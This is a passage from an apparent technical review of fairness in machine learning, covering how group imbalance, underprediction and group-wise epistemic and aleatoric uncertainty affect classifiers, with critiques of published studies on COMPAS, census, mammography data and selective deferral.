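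Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, prove a theorem about this effect. Their classifier ignores group membership and predicts "positive" wherever the pooled probability of a positive is at least one half. If group A's share α is above one half, then under certain conditions

gap in true positive rates ≥ C·(α − ½),

where C is a positive number that depends on the data. Changing the shares to 50–50 would also reduce the gap by at least this amount. Ma and colleagues conclude that group-size imbalance alone creates a gap that grows at least linearly.

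"Alone" means that each group's own distribution stays fixed, but the two distributions must differ. Just below the decision boundary, a person from group B must be more likely to be positive than a person from A with the same features, so that a larger share for B raises the pooled probability of being positive there. Just above the boundary, a larger share for B must not lower that probability. Group B must also make up a larger share of the positives just below the boundary than of all positives, and enough positives must lie there. With balanced data, A's true positive rate must be at least as high as B's. The growth is linear only if the quantities that make up C do not shrink towards zero as α rises.

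The lending example violates two of these conditions. Increasing B's share lowers the pooled repayment rate of strong applicants, but not enough for them to be denied loans. The applicants also form three clusters instead of being spread along the boundary, so the gap jumps from 7 points to 29 when B's share drops below one third, and then stays there. The general effect can therefore occur without the theorem's conditions, but its steady growth depends on them.

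If the groups have the same probability of a positive at every value of the features, their shares don't affect the classifier. If people from B are *less* likely to be positive just below the boundary, adding more of them makes the classifier stricter. Ma and colleagues note that a lower overall rate of positives in group B pushes in this direction. This is a serious limitation because disadvantaged groups often have lower recorded rates of good outcomes. A separate theorem in the same paper covers groups whose rates differ.

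For a trained model, the guaranteed gap is smaller by an error term with two parts. The part due to sampling vanishes with more data, but the part due to models too simple to represent the true probabilities remains.

Ma and colleagues also simulated the effect with logistic regression, a linear method for predicting probabilities, on artificial data with 15 features. The training set always held 6,000 people, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group, while group B shrank from 3,000 people to 60. The gap in true positive rates generally rose as B shrank, but overall performance stayed comparatively stable. Group B's number and share fell together, so the simulation does not strictly separate their effects. The falling share is probably the main cause, because a single model with 15 features has little variance when trained on 6,000 people.

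### Sample size bias and underrepresentation bias

Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, define two quantities to distinguish the effects of a small data set from those of a lopsided one. *Sample size bias* is the fairness gap of a model trained on m examples minus the gap it would approach with unlimited data, which they approximate with the largest available training set. *Underrepresentation bias* is the gap at a given split between the groups minus the gap at the population's split, with the total number of examples held constant. Either bias is negative when the small or lopsided training set produces the smaller gap.

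The second definition mixes the effect of a group's weight with the effect of its number of examples. If women's share of 1,000 examples falls from 31% to 1%, their number also falls from 310 to 10, so the model has less information about them. A cleaner test would keep the 310 women and change only their weight.

The experiments used three standard data sets, including US and Dutch census records and COMPAS, which contains records on US criminal defendants. Zhioua and colleagues trained models on 30 different samples for each sample size or split and averaged the gaps. Sample sizes for COMPAS ranged from 10 to 2,000. When they varied the split, they kept the total sample size fixed, for instance at 1,000, and looked most closely at shares below 2% and above 98%.

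Sample size bias shrank as the training set grew, and underrepresentation bias shrank as the split between groups in the training data approached the population's. Gaps in true and false positive rates changed much more than gaps in overall error, which combines false positives and false negatives.

Zhioua and colleagues then altered the data so that 90% of men and 10% of women had a positive label. Smaller samples now mostly led to smaller gaps, with a bias of up to 0.38. Very lopsided splits also mostly led to smaller gaps. When the labels did not differ between the sexes, sample size bias was close to zero, but lopsided splits widened the gap.

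They attribute the first result to how the model used sex as a feature. With few examples, sex contributed little to the predictions, and its contribution rose as the sample grew. In an extreme case, suppose 990 of 1,000 people are men, and about 90% of the men and 10% of the women are positive. A model that predicts "positive" for everyone is right about 89% of the time and has a true positive rate of 100% for both sexes, but it is wrong about nine in ten women. A small gap in one measure can thus be a sign that the model has learned almost nothing about the smaller group.

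Zhioua and colleagues say that small or unbalanced training sets lead to an underestimate of discrimination. They tested the models on population-sized test sets, so a model trained on few examples really did have a smaller fairness gap. "Underestimate" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the gap was measured wrongly. The mistake would be to assume that a model trained on more data will have the same gap.

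Another experiment used the Dutch census data to train models on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women. Adding randomly chosen women widened the gap between men and women on every measure except one based on how well the model ranks people, while adding only women with positive labels narrowed it. Random additions bring the groups closer to equal size but also give the model better evidence that women in these records are less likely to have positive labels.

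### Underprediction

Models often predict a rare outcome less often than it occurs, and the shortfall can be worse for a smaller group. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) measures this with an *underestimation score*, the number of positives a model predicts in a group divided by the actual number. In US census data, 11% of women earned more than $50,000. A model made of 50 decision trees was 86% accurate and one made of five was 85% accurate, but the five-tree model predicted high earnings for only 6% of women, a score of about 0.55. Both models underpredicted high earners overall, and more so among women.

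Cunningham and Delany attribute the pattern to *underfitting*, which occurs when a model is too simple to capture the detail in the data. Developers often keep models simple on purpose, a practice called regularisation, to stop the models from fitting chance patterns. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) used artificial college-admissions data in which the two groups were the same size. They found that stronger regularisation and noisier features both worsened underprediction for the disadvantaged group.

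Another test suggests that a group's size matters less than its rate of positives. Cunningham and Delany added a made-up minority to two small data sets and trained neural networks on them. When the minority formed 30% of both the positive and the negative cases, the networks underpredicted positives about equally for the minority and overall. When it formed only 15% of the positive cases, they underpredicted more for the minority.

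Underprediction can also favour a group. In the COMPAS data, white defendants were the smaller group, and a simple decision tree underpredicted their reoffending in particular. This tree was also more accurate on new cases than a much larger one, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen it.

The underestimation score can miss a difference in true positive rates, because false positives can make up for false negatives. In the lending example with group B at 5%, the lender approves 100 of 300 applicants from each group, and 140 in each would repay. The score is 0.71 for both groups, although their true positive rates differ by 29 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of pupils' answers, describes a case where the errors do not cancel. Answers by pupils who are not learning English dominate the training data and so largely determine the boundary for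 a high score. If those pupils receive more of the undeserved high scores, and English learners miss more of the deserved ones, the predicted gap in scores between the two groups exceeds the real one.

O'Neill and Costello (2023), in *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, trace underprediction to small samples. They argue that a model's prediction for a new person depends on the few people with similar features, and that a smaller group supplies fewer of them. They start from the *rule of succession*, which estimates a probability as (K + 1)/(N + 2) after K positives among N cases, on the assumption that every true rate was equally likely beforehand. If all 16 similar men and all four similar women are high earners, the estimate is 17/18, or 94%, for the next man and 5/6, or 83%, for the next woman.

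This argument alone does not explain the pattern. An estimate of 83% is well above one half, so a model that gives yes-or-no answers would still classify the woman as a high earner. Ordinary decision trees also use the raw proportion, which is 100% in both cases.

O'Neill and Costello's second mechanism is more convincing. If 40 out of 100 women with the same features are high earners, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for all 100, so the model misses all 40 high earners. More data would not help, because the cause is the cutoff at one half. Groups with a low rate of positives are affected most, since fewer of their members have features that put them above the cutoff.

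The evidence also favours this mechanism. O'Neill and Costello trained decision trees on the census and COMPAS data and compared predicted with actual rates in more than 70 subsets. A measure that combined a subset's rate of positives with how many of its members had rare combinations of features had a correlation with the error of 0.56 in the census data and 0.85 in COMPAS. The correlations for the rate of positives alone were 0.50 and 0.86, so including rare combinations, the part of the measure that reflects small samples, added little in the census data and nothing in COMPAS.

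## Measuring epistemic uncertainty group by group

The hundred hospitals in the earlier example could see their epistemic uncertainty by comparing their models, because each had trained on a different sample of women. A single hospital has only one data set. To find out how much its predictions depend on the particular patients in that data set, the hospital has to derive several plausible models from it and measure how much they disagree.

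### Several predictions for one patient

An ordinary neural network has a single number for each of its *weights*, the parameters that determine how features affect the prediction. A *Bayesian neural network* instead has a probability distribution for each weight, typically with its own mean and standard deviation. The developer starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. Training then shifts and narrows the distributions to fit the examples. To make a prediction, a computer draws one value for every weight and runs the network. Repeating this ten times gives ten predictions for the same scan.

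Training narrows the distributions of some weights much more than others. Thousands of scans constrain a weight that affects all patients, but when a weight matters only for women, only the women's scans constrain it. Its distribution therefore stays wide, and the predictions for women vary more from draw to draw. In the earlier example about pay, estimating the coefficients added about ten times as much error for the group of 100 as for the group of 9,900, and a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would show the same ratio.

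The exact distributions take too much computation for most networks, so developers approximate them. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) used *Monte Carlo dropout*, which switches off a random selection of the network's units for each prediction. They made 50 predictions per image and treated the results as draws from a Bayesian network.

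A *deep ensemble* is a simpler method, in which the developer trains several ordinary networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The networks make similar predictions where the data narrowly constrain what they can learn, but may learn different rules where many fit about equally well.

### Splitting the spread

*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares an ensemble to a group of doctors. The uncertainty is aleatoric if every doctor says the case is too unclear to diagnose, and epistemic if the doctors give confident but contradictory diagnoses.

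A common formula turns this into numbers. Suppose M networks give a patient the tumour probabilities p₁, …, p_M, with average p̄. Then

epistemic uncertainty = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²,

aleatoric uncertainty = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ).

Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the networks' predicted probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p) across the networks, where p is each network's predicted probability. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so this is the average randomness that would remain if each network's probability were correct. The two uncertainties add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean of the networks' probabilities.

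| | Five predictions | Average | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, sharp scan | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Man, blurred scan | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both patients have an average prediction of 50%, but more scans of similar patients would probably help only the woman. Her aleatoric figure of 0.17 may also be inaccurate, because the formula averages the noise implied by the networks' probabilities, and those may be wrong if the networks were trained on few women's scans. If her scan is clear enough for an expert to diagnose with certainty, her true aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

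Kendall and Gal tested how epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty change with the amount of training data. They trained a network to estimate distances in outdoor photographs, using a quarter, half or all of a data set. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5. The definitions predict this pattern, at least when the new data come from the same source as the test photographs.

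### A ratio between groups

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose treating unequal uncertainty between groups as a kind of unfairness in itself. The usual fairness measures are calculated from a model's decisions and don't account for how firmly the data support them. A lender's model might approve two groups at the same rate and make equally few mistakes about both, yet training it on slightly different data might reverse many more decisions in one group than in the other.

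Their measure is a ratio:

uncertainty ratio = average uncertainty in group 0 / average uncertainty in group 1.

They compute the ratio separately for epistemic, aleatoric and total uncertainty, and regard a value between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. They call group 0 the minority, but they choose it sometimes by size and sometimes because the model performs worse for that group. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't always mean that the smaller group has the higher uncertainty.

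They first tested the measure on artificial data with two features. In one data set, a Bayesian network was 95% accurate for both groups, with nearly equal false positive and false negative rates. Its epistemic uncertainty was 0.0011 for one group and 0.0004 for the other, a ratio of 2.75. (The text of the paper gives 275, apparently because of a lost decimal point.)

Group size can't explain this ratio, because each group had 100 positive and 100 negative examples. However, the variance of each feature was 100 in the less certain group and 5 in the other. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a group with more variable features can have a higher variance in its predictions, even with the same number of examples.

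The equal accuracy is less convincing. According to the published formulas for the data, even the best rule would misclassify about 11% of the more varied group and almost nobody in the other. The test set had only about 40 people from each group, so an accuracy of 95% means just two mistakes. On a larger test set, the accuracies would probably have differed as well.

Another artificial data set had an aleatoric ratio of 4.68, again with 95% accuracy in both groups, and the less certain group had an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.4926. Kuzucu and colleagues evidently add up the uncertainty for both labels, which doubles every value in the formula above and makes 0.5 the maximum. A value of 0.4926 therefore means that the network gave almost everyone in the group a probability close to 50%. But the network was right about 95% of the group, so the labels cannot be close to random. The value is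 useful as a sign that the network was far too unsure about this group, but it doesn't measure noise in the data.

Equal uncertainty doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. On a third data set, the two groups had almost the same epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but the network was 74% accurate for one and 93% for the other. An auditor who used only the uncertainty ratio would have missed this 19-point gap.

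### Larger groups with higher uncertainty

Kuzucu and colleagues then used the COMPAS dataset, which has records on 6,172 defendants. They trained a Bayesian network to predict who would reoffend and made ten predictions for each person.

| Defendants | Number | Accuracy | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 70% | 0.0006 | 0.230 |
| White | 2,103 | 68% | 0.0004 | 0.158 |
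| Men | 4,997 | 68% | 0.0006 | 0.205 |
| Women | 1,175 | 77% | 0.0003 | 0.160 |
| Under 25 | 1,347 | 64% | 0.0010 | 0.346 |
| 25 to 45 | 3,532 | 71% | 0.0005 | 0.171 |
| Over 45 | 1,293 | 75% | 0.0002 | 0.103 |

Epistemic uncertainty is higher for Black defendants and men, who are the larger groups, so a shortage of examples is not its main cause. There are 1.5 times as many Black defendants as white ones, and their epistemic uncertainty is 1.55 times as high. There are more than four times as many men as women, and men have twice the epistemic uncertainty. Defendants under 25 and over 45 are almost equally numerous, but their epistemic uncertainty differs by a factor of 4.35.

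Kuzucu and colleagues take this as a strength of the measure, because it can reveal a lack of useful data that a simple count would miss. They suggest that the cause is class imbalance among black and male defendants, but their own counts contradict this. The labels are nearly balanced for those groups, since 52% of black defendants and 48% of men reoffended. They are less balanced for white defendants (39%) and women (35%).

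The balance of labels may still matter, in the opposite way. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 2% only to about 4%. The same disagreement about the odds therefore produces a much larger variance near 50% than near 0% or 100%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) shows that the variance can never exceed p̄(1 − p̄), however much the networks disagree. Since about half of the black and male defendants reoffended, predictions for them probably lie closer to 50%, where the variance can be larger.

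Toure and Stephens correct for this by dividing the variance for each label by twice the label's average probability. With two labels, their measure is proportional to the share of a person's total uncertainty that is epistemic. Applying the correction to the published group averages reduces the ratio of black to white defendants' epistemic uncertainty from 1.55 to about 1.06, which Kuzucu and colleagues would count as fair. The ratio for women to men moves from 0.50 to about 0.64, and for the youngest to the oldest from 4.35 to about 1.29. These figures are rough, because the correction should be made for each person before averaging. Still, much of the racial difference seems to be a side effect of using variance. The difference between men and women is more robust, perhaps because men's criminal records vary more.

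The network was also overconfident, which makes its uncertainty hard to interpret. Its total uncertainty for white defendants was 0.158. The error rate implied by a probability is never larger than this measure, so if the network's probabilities had been correct, it would have been wrong about at most 15.8% of white defendants. It was wrong about 32%. For black defendants, the limit was 23% and the actual error rate was 30%. The network was less uncertain about white defendants but was wrong about them no less often, so much of its lower uncertainty was unjustified confidence.

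### Would adding women help the men?

Kuzucu and colleagues suggest "balancing samples across gender" as a possible solution for COMPAS. This is a strange remedy because women already have the lower epistemic uncertainty. Matching the number of men would take records of another 3,822 women. If each group's uncertainty depended only on its own examples and fell in proportion to 1/n, women's uncertainty would drop to less than a quarter of its current level. The ratio of women's uncertainty to men's would fall from 0.50 to about 0.12, further from equality.

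Adding women to the data would reduce uncertainty about men only to the extent that the same patterns predict reoffending in both sexes. Even then, adding the same number of men would probably help men more. The developer could instead balance the data by discarding 3,822 men. That might bring the ratio closer to 1, but only by making predictions for men less certain. Closing a gap by making one group worse off without helping the other is called *levelling down*.

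Collecting data on more women who reoffended might help with a different problem, false negatives among women. The network missed 67% of these women, compared with 39% of the men who reoffended, and the data include only 413 of them. However, Kuzucu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which balancing by gender did not make predictions fairer for women.

Another part of their analysis points towards collecting more data on men. They compared each defendant's uncertainty with the average among the most similar defendants, on the principle that similar people should receive similarly certain predictions. Using the epistemic version of this measure, they concluded that men and black defendants who reoffended might benefit most from additional data. This conclusion fits the group averages better than balancing by gender does.

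### Census records and video diaries

The results for Adult, a standard version of the US census data on income, look like the expected effect of group size. White people outnumber black people by 25,933 to 2,817, and epistemic uncertainty is 151 times as high for black people. It is 521 times as high for women as for men, but ratios this large are suspicious.

Both ratios have denominators very close to zero, 0.0000006 for white people and 0.00000006 for men, so a tiny absolute change in either denominator would change the ratio enormously. The second ratio, 521, also doesn't match the published values. Dividing the women's 0.0001 by the men's 0.00000006 gives about 1,700, and rounding can't explain the difference.

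The results contain other contradictions. Total uncertainty cannot be smaller than its aleatoric part, but the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.01 for every group and the total is between 0.0003 and 0.0008. The text also describes the epistemic gap between the sexes as a bias against men, but in the table women have the higher uncertainty.

The network also predicted poorly. An aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01 would mean that nearly all its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, yet it misclassified 27% of men. It classified 86% of black people and 87% of women correctly, but predicting a low income for everyone would have been correct for 87% and 89%. When a network gives extreme probabilities, their variance is bound to be small, and the ratio between two such variances is weak evidence of how much the network has learned about each group.

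The third real data set, D-Vlog, contains features from YouTube video diaries by 639 women and 322 men, and the task is to identify which speakers are depressed. Women are the larger group, unlike in COMPAS and Adult. Kuzucu and colleagues used an ensemble of five networks because the data were too complex for their Bayesian network. With sound and images together, the epistemic uncertainty was the same for both sexes, but the ensemble was 59% accurate for women and 73% for men. With sound alone, the epistemic uncertainty was 1.38 times as high for women as for men, and the aleatoric uncertainty was 1.32 times as high.

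Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the data were prepared. D-Vlog's creators cut every video after 596 seconds, and the videos of depressed women ran to 667 seconds on average, so women lost more of what they said. This is a plausible cause of aleatoric uncertainty, since the missing speech might have settled some cases and adding more videos cut in the same way would not restore it. But it doesn't fully account for the results, because the cut also removed images, and with images alone the ratios were close to 1. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that the effect doesn't show there because the ensemble did poorly on both sexes.

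The paper also argues that the usual fairness measures missed the problem when the model used only sound. But three of the four measures in its table did flag it, with values outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. When the model used both sound and images, the uncertainty ratios were exactly 1.00, even though accuracy differed between groups by 14 points.

None of the published ratios has an error margin. This is a serious omission, because a variance estimated from ten random draws is typically off by almost half, and one estimated from five networks by about 70%. Averaging over thousands of people removes only part of this error, because the same few networks make all the predictions. Kuzucu and colleagues varied the size of the COMPAS network and found that the amount of uncertainty changed but the order of the groups did not. They also report difficulties with the range of the uncertainty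 estimates. Anyone who repeats the analysis could retrain all the networks several times and report how much the ratio varies. *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) would help with this, because it extends the split into epistemic and aleatoric parts to the fairness measure itself.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* proposes a fairness measure that accounts for uncertainty, on the grounds that a language model may be more confident about one group than another even when its accuracy is similar for both.

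### Four measures on the same mammograms

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, tested how much differences in uncertainty between subgroups depend on the uncertainty measure chosen. They used 108,190 mammograms from 33 clinical sites and trained a network to sort them into four categories of breast density. They used Monte Carlo dropout to generate 100 predictions for each test image and repeated the whole experiment five times.

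Lu and colleagues compared four measures of uncertainty. The first is the variance of the predictions. The second is one minus the highest average probability, so it is large when no category stands out. The third is the entropy of the average prediction, which is large when probability spreads over many categories. The fourth, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures how much the predictions for the two most likely categories overlap. They measured performance with *kappa*, a score for agreement with the radiologists that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

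| Patients | Share of data | Kappa | Variance (thousandths) | One minus highest probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 3.5 | 0.287 | 0.172 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 3.9 | 0.292 | 0.173 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 4.3 | 0.285 | 0.175 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 3.5 | 0.296 | 0.180 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.625 | 3.7 | 0.286 | 0.174 |

The network did worst for Hispanic patients. Their uncertainty was the highest of any group when measured by variance, but the lowest when measured by the highest probability. Asian patients had the highest uncertainty by the highest probability, entropy and the Bhattacharyya coefficient. An auditor could therefore find that the network was least certain about either Hispanic or Asian patients, depending on the measure.

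Part of the explanation is that the measures capture different things. Only the variance isolates disagreement between predictions. Lu and colleagues present all four as measures of epistemic uncertainty, but the highest probability and the entropy measure total uncertainty. Both come from the average prediction, so they would treat the woman with the sharp scan and the man with the blurred one the same.

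Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race. Even the largest differences between racial groups are only about twice the standard deviation across the five repetitions. The variance was the same for Asian and white patients, although there were about 45 times as many white patients. Perhaps breast density looks similar enough across racial groups for the network to learn about one group from the others.

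Scanner type made a larger difference. The rarest scanners, which produced 2.5% of the images, had the lowest kappa, 0.551, and by far the highest variance, 5.9. But when uncertainty was measured by the highest probability, they had the lowest uncertainty of all scanner types. The second-rarest type, with 5.4% of the images, also had a low kappa, 0.599, but the lowest variance. Variance was highest for the worst-served group by both race and scanner, but relying on it would have missed the second-rarest scanner type.

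### More data from where?

Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that can be "explained away given enough data". Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this description is wrong unless one specifies where the data come from.

The proof uses an example with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every label is a coin flip. In the second, every label is the same, but nobody knows whether it is positive or negative, and both are equally likely. A model can therefore only predict 50% for a case in the second region. This uncertainty is epistemic, since someone who knew the rule for that region would have none. A single example from the second region would remove it, but more examples from the first would not reduce it, however many were added.

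Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the usual source can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. If all of a hospital's scans come from a men's clinic, much of the uncertainty about women may be of the second kind. More scans from the same clinic would not reduce that part, but a small number from another clinic might reduce it a lot.

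More often, the usual source supplies a few members of the group. Young proves that extra data then eventually reduce the uncertainty, but that the number of examples required is inversely proportional to the group's share. If the labels in the second region are right only 90% of the time, the proof shows that at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains until the data set contains an average of about 0.8 examples from that region. This is a severe obstacle for a group that makes up one in a million examples, but if women make up 5% of an archive, it disappears after the first few dozen scans, and ordinary data collection works, though slowly.

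Kendall and Gal trained a network to label objects in street scenes and tested it on photographs of rooms. When they used four times as many street scenes, the epistemic uncertainty about rooms rose slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0118. With their network for estimating distances, however, four times as many outdoor photographs cut the uncertainty about rooms by two thirds. How much a network learns about one source of data from another depends on the task, as it does with scans of men and women.

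*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as tending towards zero as the sample grows. It also notes that research on unequal uncertainty, including the work of Kuzucu and colleagues, mostly concerns fixed data sets. This matters in lending, for example, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them loans. If it rejects everyone with a certain credit pattern, its records can grow for decades without any evidence of whether those people would repay.

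Young also disputes that disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, eight small networks trained on many simulated versions of the two-region problem. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, but the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 later, because every network had learned to answer 50%, the best available answer. The usual formula would then classify the uncertainty as aleatoric. If networks learn to fall back on an average answer for members of an unfamiliar group, their agreement could make the group look well understood.

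When an ensemble is trained on one ordinary data set, its measured uncertainty depends partly on the training settings. For linear models with more coefficients than examples, Young shows that the variance of the predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the measured uncertainty even though the data are the same. Heiss and colleagues note that settings such as the learning rate and the batch size also affect an ensemble's diversity, and that developers usually choose them without considering this.

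Dividing one group's variance by another's avoids part of this difficulty. In Young's linear example, changing the scale of the starting weights multiplies everyone's variance by the same factor, so the ratio between groups stays the same. This may be why the order of the groups in COMPAS stayed the same when the size of the network changed. The argument fails if a setting affects the groups differently, as it might when one group lies much further from most of the training data.

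Heiss and colleagues correct the estimates with two scaling factors, one for the aleatoric part and one for the disagreement between networks. They choose the pair that gives the best predictions on a separate set of labelled examples. If 95% of those examples are men, the correction will mostly suit men, so a developer who wants to compare the sexes should check it on women separately.

### Can the two kinds be told apart?

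All of these comparisons assume that the formula separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested twelve methods on ImageNet that produce a range of predictions for each image, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They split the uncertainty with a formula based on entropy instead of variance. For every method, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so images with high estimated epistemic uncertainty usually had high estimated aleatoric uncertainty too. They concluded that the two estimates capture practically the same thing.

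de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is a poor test. If blurred photographs are also rare, both kinds of uncertainty really are higher for them, and accurate estimates have to rise together. This can easily happen with demographic groups. A collection might have few photographs of dark-skinned people and also hold less usable information in each one, because of the way cameras were designed. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated the objection, but by their estimate the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet was at most 0.45.

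De Jong and colleagues instead varied one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on 1% to 100% of a data set, which should affect only the epistemic estimate. Then they kept the size fixed and shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should affect mainly the aleatoric estimate. They used four data sets of images, wines and brain signals, and four ways of producing several predictions.

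No method fully separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. With the entropy formula, the epistemic estimates fell as the data grew, as they should, but the aleatoric estimates rose even though the noise in the data had not changed. This is probably because networks trained on few examples tend to give overly extreme probabilities, which imply little noise. If the same happens within a data set, a small group could appear to have cleaner data than a large one only because the networks have seen few of its members.

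On ImageNet, an ensemble that de Jong and colleagues trained from scratch did better. Its epistemic estimates changed with the amount of data but hardly at all with label shuffling, while its aleatoric estimates changed with both. This is encouraging for group comparisons, which depend mostly on epistemic uncertainty. The result did not hold for networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a smaller image dataset. Their epistemic estimates were very low, and the two kinds of uncertainty were almost fully mixed.

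Many developers build models in this second way, especially in medicine, where data are scarce. Lu and colleagues did so for their mammograms, but they used dropout instead of an ensemble, so the result may not apply to them directly. It is still a reason to be cautious about reading their variance as a measure of missing data. De Jong and colleagues tested only averages over whole data sets, and they note that good separation on average doesn't guarantee good separation for individual cases. It also doesn't guarantee good separation for a group that makes up a small part of the average.

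*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) describes a network designed to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. One set of parameters learns to predict errors that more training could remove, and another learns to predict where human labels remain ambiguous. On five data sets, this substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates without making the predictions worse. The method needs data on which cases people find ambiguous, and such data can be scarce for a small group.

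*Position* (2025) recommends starting from the practical task instead of labeling each estimate as epistemic or aleatoric. If a hospital wants to know whether more scans of women would help, it can train its model on scans from half of the women in its training data, then from all of them, and compare the two models' errors on women in the test set. This takes more work than reading an uncertainty score and requires enough women in the test set, but it directly measures the benefit of more data.

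## What is done with uncertain predictions

A hospital that knows which of its model's predictions are uncertain can send those cases to a doctor, or give the doctor a short list of diagnoses instead of a single answer. It can also train several models and combine them. Each of these practices can affect two groups differently, even when the model is equally accurate for both.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

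In *selective classification*, or deferral, the model decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and a person decides the rest. Suppose a lender's model classifies 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It classifies 900 correctly in each group, but its confidence is lower for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 840 of 900 right | 690 of 700 right |
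| Uncertain predictions | 60 of 100 right | 210 of 300 right |
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy if loan officers decide uncertain cases and are right 80% of the time | 92% | 93% |
| Accuracy if they are right 60% of the time | 90% | 87% |

Applicants from group B wait for a manual review three times as often. Deferral also gives them worse decisions if the loan officers are right less than 70% of the time, which is the model's accuracy on its uncertain predictions about group B.

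*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines deferral under UK law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. The researchers think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Longer waits and less consistent decisions could be such a disadvantage. The lender would then have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model, set a separate threshold for each group, or show the loan officer the prediction with a warning.

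Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning on legal grounds, because it preserves information that deferral discards. They say it is uncertain whether warnings improve decisions. An officer might take the warning as a reason to reject someone the model would have approved. They cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than chance or favour groups already better off.

They also expect reoffending predictions to be deferred more often for women, because the training data contain fewer women. But in the COMPAS data, Kuzucu and colleagues found that predictions for women were less uncertain than those for men, so a single threshold would probably defer more men.

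### Errors that remain after deferral

Deferral usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate on average, but some groups gain much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues explain this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) using the *margin*, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Deferral removes the cases with margins close to zero. Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the model defers every case with a margin between −1 and 1.

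| Average margin in the group | Accuracy on all cases | Share of cases the model still decides | Accuracy on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The model's accuracy on the last group falls because its confident predictions about that group are wrong more often than right. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, deferring more predictions steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above one half and steadily lowers it if it starts below. Between the first two groups, the accuracy gap narrows from 24 points to 17, but the ratio of the second group's error rate to the first's rises from about five to twenty.

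The tests covered five data sets of photographs, X-rays and text. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate logically, the model was 65% accurate on the worst group and 77% on the next-worst. When it decided only the half of the cases it was most confident about and deferred the rest, these figures rose to 75% and 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, deferral lowered the worst group's accuracy.

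When each model was trained to reduce the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, the worst group's accuracy rose with deferral on all five data sets, though small gaps remained on two.

Jones and colleagues chose data sets on which models learn misleading shortcuts, and defined groups by where those shortcuts fail. Patients in one such group have fluid around the lungs but no chest tube, and a model that relies on the tube can be confidently wrong about them. If a group is merely rare, the model may make fewer confident errors about it, and deferral may do less harm.

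### Deferral after rebalancing

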